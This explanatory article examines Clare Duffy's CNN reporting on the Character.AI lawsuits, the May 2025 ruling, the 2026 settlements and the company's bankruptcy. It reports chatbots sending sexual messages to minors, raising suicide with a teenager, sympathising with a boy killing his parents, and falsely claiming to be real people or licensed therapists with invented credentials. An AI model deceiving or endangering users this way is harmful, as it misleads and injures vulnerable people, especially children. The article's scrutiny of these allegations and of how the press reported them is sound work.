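# Clare Duffy's CNN reporting on the Character.AI lawsuits and harms to teenage users

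## Who is Clare Duffy, and what has she reported about Character.AI?

Clare Duffy is a CNN reporter who covers large technology companies. Since October 2024 she has followed the lawsuits in which parents accuse Character.AI, a chatbot company, of harming their children. The first parent to sue was Megan Garcia, a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. Duffy interviewed Garcia for *‘There are no guardrails.’* the week after she sued. Other families then filed lawsuits too. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, as Duffy reported in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Nine months later the company filed for bankruptcy, which Duffy covered in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

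### Duffy's work at CNN

Before joining CNN, Duffy covered banking and the footwear and clothing trade at the Portland Business Journal. Her story there about inequities in small business lending won first place from the Northwest chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists. At CNN, she received a Front Page Award from the Newswomen's Club of New York for covering Google's job cuts in 2023. CNN (2024) gave these details in a press release of 12 November, when it launched her weekly podcast, *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy*.

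Duffy says her CNN podcast, *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy*, aims to explain new tools in plain language and encourage listeners to try them "without getting played by them". The first two episodes covered deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) and how much parents should post about their children online. Later episodes covered sports betting apps, automated pricing and assaults by rideshare drivers. An episode in March 2026 was about a Los Angeles jury's finding that Meta and YouTube had knowingly built addictive platforms that harmed a young woman's mental health.

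In CNN's *More Young People are Using AI Chatbots. Is it Safe?* (2026), an episode from 13 January 2026, Duffy's guest was Julie Scelfo, a campaigner who founded the nonprofit Mothers Against Media Addiction. Scelfo advises parents on what they should know about chatbots and what they can do now to protect their children.

### How Character.AI works

Character.AI is a platform where people exchange messages with artificial characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had both worked on AI at Google, launched it in 2021, according to Duffy's bankruptcy report. But according to Common Sense Media's *Character.AI*, a risk review by an American nonprofit that rates media for parents, the two men left Google in 2022 because they thought it was too slow to release AI products. Both have since returned to Google, which the families also sued. Within just over a year, CNN reported, Character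 Technologies, the company behind the platform, announced a $1 billion valuation after a $150 million funding round. It still had only about 70 employees in mid-2025.

Users choose a character or make their own. Other users created many of the available characters, which often imitate celebrities or fictional figures. In *An autistic teen’s parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill them*, Duffy mentioned Edward Cullen, the vampire from *Twilight*, and bots that recommend books or help people practise a foreign language. She also found a bot on the platform's homepage named "Step Dad" and described as "aggressive, abusive, ex military, mafia leader".

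The replies come from a large language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage plausibly. In this kind of chat, the passage is a description of the character plus the conversation so far, so the model continues it in the character's voice. Replies from Character.AI's bots may also describe facial expressions or gestures, which Duffy singled out as one of the things that set the platform apart. The model produces these descriptions in the same way as the dialogue, but they suggest to the reader that the character has a body and a mood.

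A user may invent the character, but the company's model writes the replies. Matthew Bergman, Garcia's lawyer, made this point when he told Duffy how the case differed from his suits against social media companies. He said there was "nothing social" about the exchange, because the material that reached Setzer came from Character.AI and not from other people. Users can edit a bot's reply, which complicates reading a chat log, although the platform labels such replies "edited", according to Michigan Public's *Lawsuit* (2024).

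Character.AI is the best-known companion chatbot, a type of chatbot built to hold personal, continuing conversations in the role of a friend, partner or fictional character. ChatGPT, by contrast, is a general assistant. In *Senators demand information from AI companion apps following kids’ safety concerns, lawsuits*, Duffy distinguished companion apps by their customisation, which lets people build bots with a persona and personality traits or talk to bots that strangers have built. Reporting on a study of three such apps in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*, Duffy added that custom bots often have fewer limits on how they can speak to users. Common Sense Media defines the category by its purpose of meeting social needs, and lists features that serve this purpose, including talk of feelings and opinions and a "relationship" that carries over from one conversation to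 the next.

The company has preferred to call its product entertainment. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in June 2025, told Duffy in *Here's how Character.AI's new CEO plans to address fears* (CNN, 3 July 2025) that he wanted people to co-create stories with characters instead of passively consuming social media. Both descriptions can be true of the same app, since one user may be writing vampire fiction while another confides in a bot every night. The distinction between Character.AI and general assistants isn't firm either. Duffy noted in the same article that people were increasingly forming personal connections with ChatGPT too.

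How old a user had to be depended on where one looked. In October 2024 Duffy reported three different answers:

- Character.AI's own website gave a minimum age of 13.
- Apple's App Store listed the app as 17+.
- The Google Play Store listed it as appropriate for teens.

A Google spokesperson later said that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on Google Play (Gold, *More families sue Character.AI developer*). These thresholds did little to stop younger children. As late as July 2025, CNN reported, the company did not ask new users to verify the birth date they entered. It therefore had no age assurance at sign-up, meaning any method of estimating or verifying age beyond asking for a birth date.

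### The reports, and who wrote them

Duffy's work on the company comprises at least seven articles and the podcast episode.

| Date | Source | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2024 | Duffy | Interview with Megan Garcia about her son's death and her lawsuit |
| 10 December 2024 | Duffy | Two Texas families sue and ask a court to take the platform offline |
| 3 April 2025 | Duffy | Two US senators question three makers of companion apps about safety |
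| 30 April 2025 | Duffy | Common Sense Media advises against companion apps for anyone under 18 |
| 3 July 2025 | Duffy | Interview with Karandeep Anand, the new chief executive |
| 7 January 2026, updated the following week | Duffy | Character.AI, its founders and Google agree to settle five cases |
| 13 January 2026 | CNN | Podcast episode on young people's use of chatbots, with Julie Scelfo |
| October 2026 | CNN | The company files for bankruptcy and seeks a buyer |

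The table omits two important CNN stories because Duffy did not write them. Hadas Gold, with a contribution from Lisa Eadicicco, reported the lawsuits that three more families filed in September 2025. The next month, in *After a wave of lawsuits, Character.AI will no longer let teens chat*, Eadicicco, with a contribution from Gold, reported the company's announcement that it would end open-ended chat (free back-and-forth conversation with a bot) for users under 18. Duffy refers to that ban in her reports on the settlements and the bankruptcy, which probably makes it easy to credit her with the original story.

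CNN distributes its stories to more than 1,000 news organisations through a service called CNN Newsource, and local broadcasters across the United States published Duffy's articles on their own sites. The copies sometimes differ. In the first version of the settlements story, Duffy cited a court filing from "Wednesday". The later version gives the date as 7 January and adds a joint statement that the company and the families' lawyers issued almost a week after the filing.

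The photo caption in the bankruptcy report dates the filing to a Tuesday, which would be 13 October 2026, but Reuters' *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, to sell some assets to Disney* (2026) reports that the company announced on Monday that it had already filed.

### The legal terms

Most of these articles are about civil lawsuits. A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the people suing (the plaintiffs) give their version of the facts and the law. Their claims remain allegations until they prove them or the other side admits them. Garcia's complaint and the Texas families' complaint included screenshots of chats. Screenshots are stronger evidence than a summary, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which ones to include.

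Garcia filed a wrongful-death suit, a civil claim by a family or estate that someone's fault caused a death. She also sued under product liability law, which holds makers and suppliers responsible for harm caused by defects in their products. Duffy reported that the Texas families called Character.AI a "defective and deadly product". They were making a legal claim as well as expressing anger, because a product-liability case needs a product and a defect.

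Defendants often respond with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case early because the claims would fail in law even if every alleged fact were true. A judge who denies the motion lets the case continue but makes no finding about what happened. Judge Anne Conway made this kind of ruling in May 2025, when she let Garcia's product-liability and wrongful-death claims go forward. The decision is covered in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*.

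A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually before a court has ruled on the facts. The company filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, the US procedure in which a business reorganises or sells itself under court supervision.

### How Duffy builds a report

Duffy's articles are news reports, and most combine a document with interviews or statements. For the first, she drew on Garcia's complaint, spoke to Garcia and Bergman, and printed replies from Character.AI and Google. Senators Alex Padilla and Peter Welch gave their letter to CNN before anyone else, and Duffy quoted it at length. None of the three companies that received the letter responded immediately. For the article on Common Sense Media, she used the nonprofit's report and a call with its researchers, then asked the companies to respond to the criticism. The chief executive of the firm behind Nomi, one of the three apps in the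 study, agreed that children should not use the app. Character.AI's spokesperson objected that the company had not seen the full report.

CNN sometimes tested the product itself. For the Texas story, it tried out bots that presented themselves as therapists. Such tests can show that a bot existed and what it wrote that day, but not how often a teenager would encounter one. Duffy used direct observation again in the Anand interview, describing a "Therapist" character that still called itself licensed, under a disclaimer that it was not a real person or a professional. Anand told her that he was confident in the safety improvements since 2024. He also wanted the company's model to understand context better, so that it would not censor mentions of blood in vampire role play. In a note to users the month before, he had named a "less overbearing" safety filter as one of his top priorities.

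Duffy's lawsuit stories contain much more detail from the families than from Character.AI, an imbalance she could do little about. The company told her in both October and December 2024 that it does not comment on pending litigation, and it offered general statements about safety instead of answering particular claims. Duffy deals with this mainly through attribution, attaching "alleges", "claims" or "according to the complaint" to most statements about what happened to a child.

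Duffy also reports other people's opinions without adopting them. Garcia said "There are no guardrails", the phrase used in the headline, and called the company's new safety features "too little, too late". Bergman called AI "social media on steroids", and Common Sense Media advised keeping companion apps away from everyone under 18.

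## What did the Garcia and Texas lawsuits allege, and what did Duffy's reporting add?

Duffy covered two lawsuits in 2024 that the same lawyers had filed seven weeks apart. Garcia was suing over a death, while the children in the Texas case were alive and their parents argued that the app still put them at risk.

### Sewell Setzer's ten months on Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III turned 14 on 31 March 2023. His mother believes he began using Character.AI on 14 April. Most of what follows is her account from the complaint in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), which no court has tested.

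By May or June he was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom, and he left his school's junior varsity basketball team. The school cited him six times for lateness because he could not wake up in the morning, and disciplined him once for falling asleep in class. Late in 2023 he began paying for the app's $9.99 monthly subscription with a cash card meant for school vending machine snacks.

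His parents saw the change and found him a therapist, who met him five times in November and December. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder, and recommended less time on social media. Neither the therapist nor his parents knew what he was doing on Character.AI.

Most of his conversations were with bots named after characters from *Game of Thrones*. He grew most attached to one called Daenerys, or "Dany". The complaint includes screenshots of sexual messages from several bots, and alleges that he had made clear in his chats that he was a minor. He also wrote to the Daenerys bot about suicide, and according to the complaint, the bot then repeatedly brought the subject up. In another conversation in 2023, a bot allegedly ignored what he had said and turned the exchange sexual.

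On 23 February 2024, after he talked back to a teacher, his parents took his phone away until the end of the school year. He tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and her work computer. Five days later he found the phone, exchanged a few last messages with the Daenerys bot and died by suicide.

In those last messages, which Duffy quoted from a screenshot, the bot asked him to "come home", he asked what would happen if he did so right then, and the bot urged him to. Garcia's lawyers present this as encouragement to die. The bot did not mention death, and its words would also fit their romantic role-play, so the lawyers' reading depends on what he had written earlier about suicide.

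### Garcia's claims

Garcia's lawyers filed the complaint in federal court in Orlando on Tuesday, 22 October 2024, according to the court's stamp. The signature page is dated the next day, and a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, one of the two legal groups representing her, also gives Wednesday as the filing date. The suit was the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company, according to the group's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

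The complaint has eleven counts. Two are for strict product liability, one over the app's design and the other over its lack of warnings. Strict liability requires a plaintiff to show that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Two negligence counts cover the same faults and add that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a fifth count, Garcia accused the company of breaking laws against the sexual solicitation of minors. Under Florida's consumer-protection law, she argued that bots claiming to be real people or qualified therapists deceived users. She also claimed that the defendants had profited unfairly from her son's subscription and personal data. The remaining counts are for wrongful death, her son's suffering before he died, her loss of his company, and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In May 2025, Judge Conway dismissed only the emotional-distress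 claim against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) covered the ruling.

Garcia's main argument about design is that the company unnecessarily made its bots seem human. The chat window looks like an ordinary messaging app, and three dots appear before a reply, as they do when a person is typing. Bots write "uhm" and "heh", and many insist that they are real people when asked. The lawyers connect these choices with the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, which is the tendency to credit a conversational program with human intelligence. In a Google research paper that the lawyers also quote, Shazeer, De Freitas and their co-authors warned that people bring social expectations to human-like programs even when they know the programs are not human.

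That warning matters because accounts differ on what Setzer believed. His mother alleges in her complaint that he was too immature to understand that the Daenerys bot was not real. Kevin Roose, who reported on the death for The New York Times in October 2024, wrote that Setzer knew it wasn't. If Roose is right, a clearer label might have done little to help Setzer. But Garcia's case does not depend on Setzer having been fooled, since the Google paper describes people responding socially to programs they know to be artificial.

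The complaint also blames the data used to train the model, which the lawyers say included sexual and abusive material, and the lack of safeguards on what the model then produced. It lists seven alternatives that the company could have chosen:

- restricting the app to adults
- charging every user a subscription, as a way of keeping children out
- putting clear warnings inside the app
- giving users an easy way to report harm
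- offering parental controls
- setting defaults that protect young users and their privacy
- separating the human-like features from the product.

The subscription is an odd choice for this list, because Setzer was already paying for it with his snack money. In a footnote elsewhere, the lawyers say they are not claiming that an age check combined with a fee is adequate, only that some other companies at least tried it.

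The complaint links Character.AI's design to Setzer's death by citing his rapid decline after he joined, his final chat, and his therapist's view that some sort of addiction was behind his condition. The therapist's view offers limited support because the therapist, who had never heard of the app and was advising the family about social media, could recognise a dependency but could not trace it to Character.AI.

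Garcia (2025) later described the design faults somewhat differently. Her written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2025 focused on emotional dependence. She said that the bots constantly mirror and validate a child's emotions, and that their memory captures a psychiatric profile of the child.

### What the interview added

The complaint states that Setzer's parents had no way of knowing what the app was. Garcia told Duffy that when she first heard her son was talking to an AI chatbot, she thought it was something like a video game. She had "no idea" that a child could log in and have sexual conversations with a bot, and she called the messages "gut wrenching to read". Her answers help explain why the family did not look at this app, even though they were already restricting screen time and paying for therapy.

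Garcia also complained that no message directed her son to a crisis helpline when he wrote about suicide. Character.AI did not answer this directly, but told Duffy that it had introduced several safety measures over the previous six months, including a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line. It said this in late October, so the measures dated from late April at the earliest, after Setzer's death in February. This timeline is consistent with Garcia's account, but the company did not admit that her son had seen no such message.

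The Independent's *The disturbing messages shared between AI Chatbot and teen* (2024) describes a sexual exchange between Setzer and the Daenerys bot during which a notice appeared saying that the AI sometimes generates replies that break the guidelines. The conversation then continued. This suggests that the company could already put notices into chats before Setzer died, which helps Garcia's argument that a crisis message was feasible.

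The contrast Bergman drew for Duffy between Character.AI and social media also matters legally. He founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had already sued Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and Discord for other families. Social media companies rely on Section 230, a 1996 US law that generally protects online services from liability for material that other people provide. The complaint therefore states that Character.AI is not social media and that the company itself provides what its bots write.

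Garcia's lawyers tested the app to try to prove that the company's model, more than the person who sets up a character, determines what the character writes. They created a character who was instructed never to kiss anyone, but she did so after a few exchanges. Another, instructed never to tell a story, told one at the first request. A third, "Clean Talker", was supposed never to swear but produced a list of curse words when asked. In a new chat, the same character was more reluctant but still gave some. These results support the lawyers' claim, but the second "Clean Talker" chat shows how much the output can vary between attempts, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from a single conversation.

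Garcia dismissed the company's new safety features as too late and told Duffy, "I wish that children weren't allowed on Character.AI." On the day she sued, the company had announced a less suggestive model for users under 18 but still allowed them on the platform. Her wish matched the first alternative in her complaint, an app for adults only.

### One reply, quoted in different ways

News outlets gave quite different impressions of one message in the complaint. During a conversation about suicide, the Daenerys bot asked Setzer whether he had a plan. He was unsure, and wrote that he would not want a painful death. In the complaint, his mother's lawyers quote the bot's answer as "That's not a reason not to go through with it" and end the quotation there.

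Duffy quoted more of what the bot said. In her version, it began with "Don't talk that way", then said "That's not a good reason not to go through with it" and "You can't do that!"

Al-Sibai's article for the website Futurism, *AI Chatbot Urged 14-Year-Old to “Go Through With” Suicide*, used only the sentence from the complaint's text. It says the bot "doubled down" and urged the boy to kill himself. Anyone who read only this version would conclude that a frightened child had hesitated and the bot had pushed him on. They might also think the exchange happened just before his death, because the article moves straight to the final messages, but the complaint gives no date for the exchange.

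As quoted in Duffy's article, the bot contradicts itself. Taken literally, its middle sentence tells Setzer that fear of pain should not hold him back, but the words on either side are protests. The sentence could be a garbled objection, or it could mean that he ought to have better reasons for staying alive. The Independent printed a different continuation, "You can't think like that! You're better than that!", which gives some support to the second reading. However, the newspaper introduced the message by saying that the bot had urged him "not to be deterred".

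Thubron's TechSpot article, *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, still repeated the shorter version after the May 2025 ruling. Both he and Al-Sibai leave out the word "good", as the lawyers' text does, so they probably took the sentence from that text and not from the screenshot. The ABA Journal was more careful, saying that the exchange appeared to normalise suicide or even encourage it.

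In July 2026, *Social media on steroids* (2026), The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's profile of Garcia's other lawyer, Meetali Jain, still included the claim that the bot never de-escalated. The longer quotation makes this hard to accept as worded. Roose also reported a separate chat in which the bot objected to the idea of suicide. The claim holds up better if de-escalating means doing more than objecting in character, such as dropping the role, ending the conversation or giving a helpline number.

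The longer version of the exchange weakens Garcia's allegation that the bot encouraged suicide, but not her complaint about missing safeguards. She told Duffy that the exchange showed a bot "prompting" a conversation about self-harm as well as continuing it, and the bot had asked her son directly whether he was considering suicide. A counsellor might ask the same question, but would then get him help. The case settled before a jury could decide between these readings.

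### The Texas families

Two mothers jointly filed the second lawsuit for their children on 9 December 2024, in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Autistic Teen's Family Says AI Bots Promoted Self-Harm, Murder* (2024) confirms the date and the court. The complaint, *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024), identifies the families only by their initials to protect them.

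J.F. began using Character.AI at 15, in about April 2023, and was 17 when his mother sued. The complaint describes him as a kind, affectionate boy with "high functioning autism" who was doing well at home school. His parents banned social media and had set his phone to block apps rated above 12+ in Apple's App Store. Character.AI was rated 12+ there until July 2024, so the setting did not block it.

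Within months, according to the complaint, he almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and had panic attacks when he tried to leave the house. He became violent when his parents restricted his screen time. His mother searched his phone in September and found nothing that explained the change. In November she found a message from him trying to persuade a younger sibling to download Character.AI, and she opened the app.

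She found chats in which one bot claimed to have harmed itself and told him that it had felt good for a moment. When he told another bot that he planned to show his parents his own injuries, it replied that they did not sound like people who would care. His lawyers concede in the complaint that the responses were "uneven", since one bot asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested that he call a hotline. They argue that help should not depend on which character a child is talking to.

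The best-known message in the case came after J.F. complained about limits on his phone. The bot wrote that it was sometimes not surprised to read news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse. It said that reading such stories "makes me understand a little bit why it happens" and that it had "no hope" for his parents.

Descriptions of this message vary in strength. In a section heading of the complaint, the lawyers state that the app encouraged J.F. to murder his parents. According to the headline on Duffy's article, the parents claim Character.AI "said it was OK to kill them", while the article itself reports an allegation that the bot "implied" he could. Michigan Public, carrying an NPR report, used "hinted". "Implied" and "hinted" are closest to the message itself, which expresses sympathy for children who kill but contains no instruction to do so. The allegation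 that the app encouraged murder also depends on other chats, including one in which a bot modelled on a celebrity repeatedly told J.F. to "do something" about his parents.

The screenshots in the Texas complaint raise fewer doubts than those in Garcia's. Some of Setzer's chats were labeled "edited," and his mother's lawyers could not tell what the bot had originally written. The Texas lawyers told NPR that nobody had edited the chats they cited. It remains unclear how much time J.F. was allowed, because the complaint says he was limited to two hours of free time a day, but the bot's message refers to a six-hour window for using his phone.

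B.R. was 11 and had used the app for almost two years. She was nine when an older child at a youth group showed it to her, and she presumably gave a false age to register. Her mother discovered she was using it in October 2024. The complaint alleges that the bots exposed her to "hypersexualized" conversations and that she developed sexualised behaviour too early. Her part of the complaint is only eight paragraphs long and reproduces none of her chats, so readers have much less to judge it by. Because of her age, the lawyers could add a claim under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of personal data from children under 13 without a parent's consent. Garcia could not have brought that claim for a 14-year-old.

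### The request to take the platform offline

Like Garcia, the Texas families asked for money and for warnings. They also asked the court to order that Character.AI "be taken offline and not returned" until the defendants could show they had fixed its dangers.

Duffy reported that the Texas request went further than the first lawsuit, which is true of access to the app. Garcia wanted the court to require warnings that the app was unsuitable for minors, filters on harmful messages, and limits on the use of children's data, but the app could have kept running in the meantime. The Texas request would have taken it offline for everyone, including adults, until the defendants proved it was safe.

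But Garcia had already asked for "algorithmic disgorgement", a drastic order to delete models built with data a company should not have had. Duffy's article on her lawsuit does not mention this request. Such an order could have destroyed the technology behind the app, depending on how much of the company's model a judge considered tainted by children's data, whereas a shutdown might have been temporary.

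The *A.F. v. Character Technologies* complaint explains why the families wanted more than warnings. J.F.'s parents had locked away his iPad and bought him a phone without apps. He had told them he would go back to Character.AI at the first chance, which could come at school or on a device they didn't know about. His lawyers argued that any remedy that left the app available to him would fail. This is a serious objection to relying on parents, but it does not show why adults should lose the app too. To justify that, the families relied on their broader claim that the product was a danger to the public.

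### CNN's test of the therapist bots

Both complaints accuse Character.AI of practising psychotherapy without a licence. Garcia's lawyers say Setzer used at least two therapy bots, one of them named "Therapist". J.F. used a "psychologist" bot that suggested his parents had stolen his childhood.

Duffy reported in December 2024 that CNN had looked for such bots itself and found several. One called itself a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy) who had worked in the field since 1999. A notice at the top of the chat warned that it was not a real person or a licensed professional, and another at the bottom described its output as fiction. When CNN asked for its credentials, the bot invented an education and a list of specialisms.

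Duffy's report supports, independently of the families' lawyers, the allegation that the app offered bots with false qualifications. It also shows that a bot could contradict the warnings displayed around it. The lawyers had run a similar test in August, in which a "Mental Health Helper" assured a tester posing as a 13-year-old that it was a real person. They had also found a "licensed CBT therapist" whose page showed at least 27.4 million chats. CNN may have come across the same character, although Duffy does not name it.

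CNN could not establish what J.F. or Setzer had read in 2023, whether either boy believed it, or whether it harmed him. The warnings had probably changed by the time CNN tested the app. In August 2024, Garcia's lawyers photographed a shorter warning in small type, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", which did not mention licensed professionals. If the boys saw only that line, they had less warning than CNN's tester did. Duffy also does not give the age on the account CNN used. Character.AI told her it was building a separate model for teenagers, so her readers could not tell whether a user registered as 15 would have received the same answers.

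## Why was Google sued, and how did the cases end?

Garcia and the Texas families sued Google as well as Character Technologies, although Google did not run the app. They argued that Google had helped create and fund it, citing a history that began before the startup existed.

### From Google to Character.AI and back

Judge Conway summarised that history in her order of 21 May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She took it from Garcia's amended complaint and, at that stage, assumed it was true.

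At Google, Shazeer and De Freitas developed LaMDA, a large language model built for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some employees also worried that people would read too much meaning into what such a program wrote. Google still encouraged the two men to stay and continue their work. According to Garcia, they began work on their own company while Google still employed them and left in November 2021, which is earlier than the date Common Sense Media gives. They opened Character.AI to the public on the web almost a year later.

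In May 2023 the startup began using Google Cloud, which supplied the specialised chips that ran its model. In exchange, Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024, Character Technologies announced that Google would license its language model. Google rehired both founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the note. The licence was non-exclusive, so the startup could keep using the model and license it to others.

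Garcia's lawyers alleged that the price of this deal was $2.7 billion. Conway repeated the figure in her order only as an allegation, and the case settled before anyone had to prove it.

Setzer used the app from April 2023 until he died in February 2024, so the licence deal came too late to have contributed to his death. To hold Google responsible for it, Garcia needed the company's earlier ties to Character.AI through the work on LaMDA and the support from Google Cloud. When the cases settled, the Associated Press (2026) gave only part of the reason for suing Google, explaining that the families had named it because of its ties to the startup after hiring the founders.

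### What Google disputed

Garcia accused Google of taking part in designing and marketing a dangerous product, and of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else do wrong. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, her lawyers at Tech Justice Law say Google was involved in developing and financing the chatbot.

Google spokesman Jose Castaneda told the ABA Journal that Google and Character.AI were separate and unrelated companies, and that Google had "never had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's model or technology. Duffy's articles included the same reply.

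In court, Google's lawyers argued more narrowly that Google had not manufactured or distributed Character.AI, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not amount to aiding its misconduct. This is easier to defend than the claim that the companies were "unrelated", since the lawyers described Google as an investor in the startup and one of its suppliers.

Neither side disputed that the founders had worked at Google and later returned, that Google had supplied cloud services, or that it held a licence. The defendants told Conway that no other company had one. The two sides disagreed about how far Google had shaped the product. Garcia's lawyers suggested that the founders invented and first built the underlying model at Google, but they made this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove directly. No court decided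 whether the claim was true.

### What Judge Conway decided in May 2025

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole lawsuit and that an app like Character.AI was not a product. Conway heard both sides on 28 April 2025, when Garcia's lawyers also asked to drop Alphabet from the case. Three weeks later Conway dismissed the claim for emotional distress and let most of the others continue.

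On free speech, the company compared its chatbots with older media, citing a 1980s case in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Conway thought the comparison was incomplete. Courthouse News quoted her as writing that the question was how Character.AI resembled media that the First Amendment already protects, and that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the app's output was speech.

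Many readers took this as a ruling that chatbot output is not speech. The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Judge* (2025) that the outputs "are not protected speech". Courthouse News introduced the passage by reporting that Conway had said language models are not speech. Tech Justice Law goes further, crediting her with concluding that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires.

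The judge's words don't support so firm a conclusion. According to Value the Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*, a copy of an Associated Press story, she limited the statement to "this stage" of the case. She also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech", which would have been pointless if she had already decided that the output wasn't speech. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), published by AEI, a Washington think tank, criticizes the ruling but describes it more accurately, as indicating that the answer to the title's question "might be no".

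FIRE, a group that defends free expression, calls the judge's analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and points out that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. It adds that a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

Conway's ruling on product liability was more definite but also limited. Courts apply product liability law to products such as cars and medicines, but have usually refused to apply it to the ideas in a book or a film. Conway treated the app as a product where the claim arose from defects in the app itself "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes her. A missing age check is easily treated as a defect in the app. The Daenerys bot's plea to "come home"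 is harder to classify, because Garcia's lawyers could call it the output of a faulty design and the company could call it expression.

The ruling allowed Garcia's strict-liability claims to proceed. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, opposes strict liability for AI. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* quotes his argument that courts see the harm in the case before them but cannot weigh the wider benefits of AI systems, so strict liability could discourage useful ones. His objection does not apply to Garcia's negligence claims.

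Conway also refused to rule out Google's liability for aiding the startup's alleged misconduct, Reuters reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025). Mealey's again overstated the ruling, reporting that Google's involvement "imputes liability to it", when Conway had decided only that Garcia could try to prove her allegations.

Duffy does not seem to have covered the ruling. None of her articles about the company dates from May or June 2025, and she does not mention the decision in her story on the settlements. She therefore left out a likely reason for the settlements, which is that the defendants had failed to end the case early and faced the cost and publicity of a trial. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits. Three more families sued four months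 later, although they may have had other reasons.

### The settlements of January 2026

Duffy reported that Character.AI, its founders and Google had agreed to settle Garcia's case in Florida and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The court filing in Garcia's case was dated 7 January 2026. The terms were not available. Character.AI and Bergman, who represented the families in all five cases, declined to comment.

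In the updated version, Duffy replaced the two refusals to comment with a joint statement from Character.AI and Bergman's firm. They said the families would continue to campaign for safer AI design and the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on safety for teenagers. The tone was much friendlier than Garcia's in October 2024, but the statement came from her lawyers and the company they had just settled with, and Duffy's article does not quote Garcia herself. The update reported no settlement terms or admission of fault.

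The Associated Press noted that judges still had to approve the settlement agreements. JURIST reported that the court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or ask to reopen the case.

The dismissal took much longer than that. On 24 November 2026, Jones (2026) wrote in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the case had been "settled and dismissed last month", meaning October. He did not give the day, so the final dismissal may have come just before or just after the company filed for bankruptcy. It is less clear how the other four cases ended, because Duffy wrote only that the company had "agreed to settle" them in her October report for CNN.

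### Why the company went bankrupt

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on Monday, 12 October 2026. The court's notice, which the company reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), gives that date, so the date in the photo caption on Duffy's article is a day late. The error may have arisen because the company signed its sale agreement with Disney and filed several motions on the 13th.

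Chief executive Colin Adams blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in the statement Duffy quoted. In his sworn declaration to the court, he cited high legal costs, the struggle to make a profit and potential investors' worries about the lawsuits, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). He also told the court that 46 states and territories were investigating the company.

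The figures suggest that the business would have been in trouble even without the lawsuits. The technology news site 404 Media took them from the declaration, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats them:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million a month |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million a month |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | $56.1 million in total |
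| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | $19.7 million in total |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million a month |
| Losses as of August 2026 | $8 million to $9 million a month |

In 2026 the company spent about $7 million a month on computing, more than it had earned in its best month, even after switching to cheaper chips and adapting freely available models instead of building its own. Jason Koebler, who wrote the 404 Media article, argued that many AI companies have similar costs, but that larger ones can raise new money or draw on advertising revenue. The lawsuits probably hurt the company most by scaring off the investors it needed to cover its losses. Duffy's headline accurately places the bankruptcy "following" the lawsuits but leaves out most of this background.

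### Disney's bid and the sale of the platform

Disney made the stalking-horse bid, the opening offer that sets the minimum in a bankruptcy auction. It offered $20 million for a non-exclusive, permanent licence to some of the company's technology. Duffy reported that former Character.AI employees hired by Disney would also help keep the platform running during the bankruptcy. Anand, the chief executive she had interviewed in 2025, had become Disney's chief technology officer in September 2026. A year earlier, Disney had ordered Character.AI to stop using its characters without permission.

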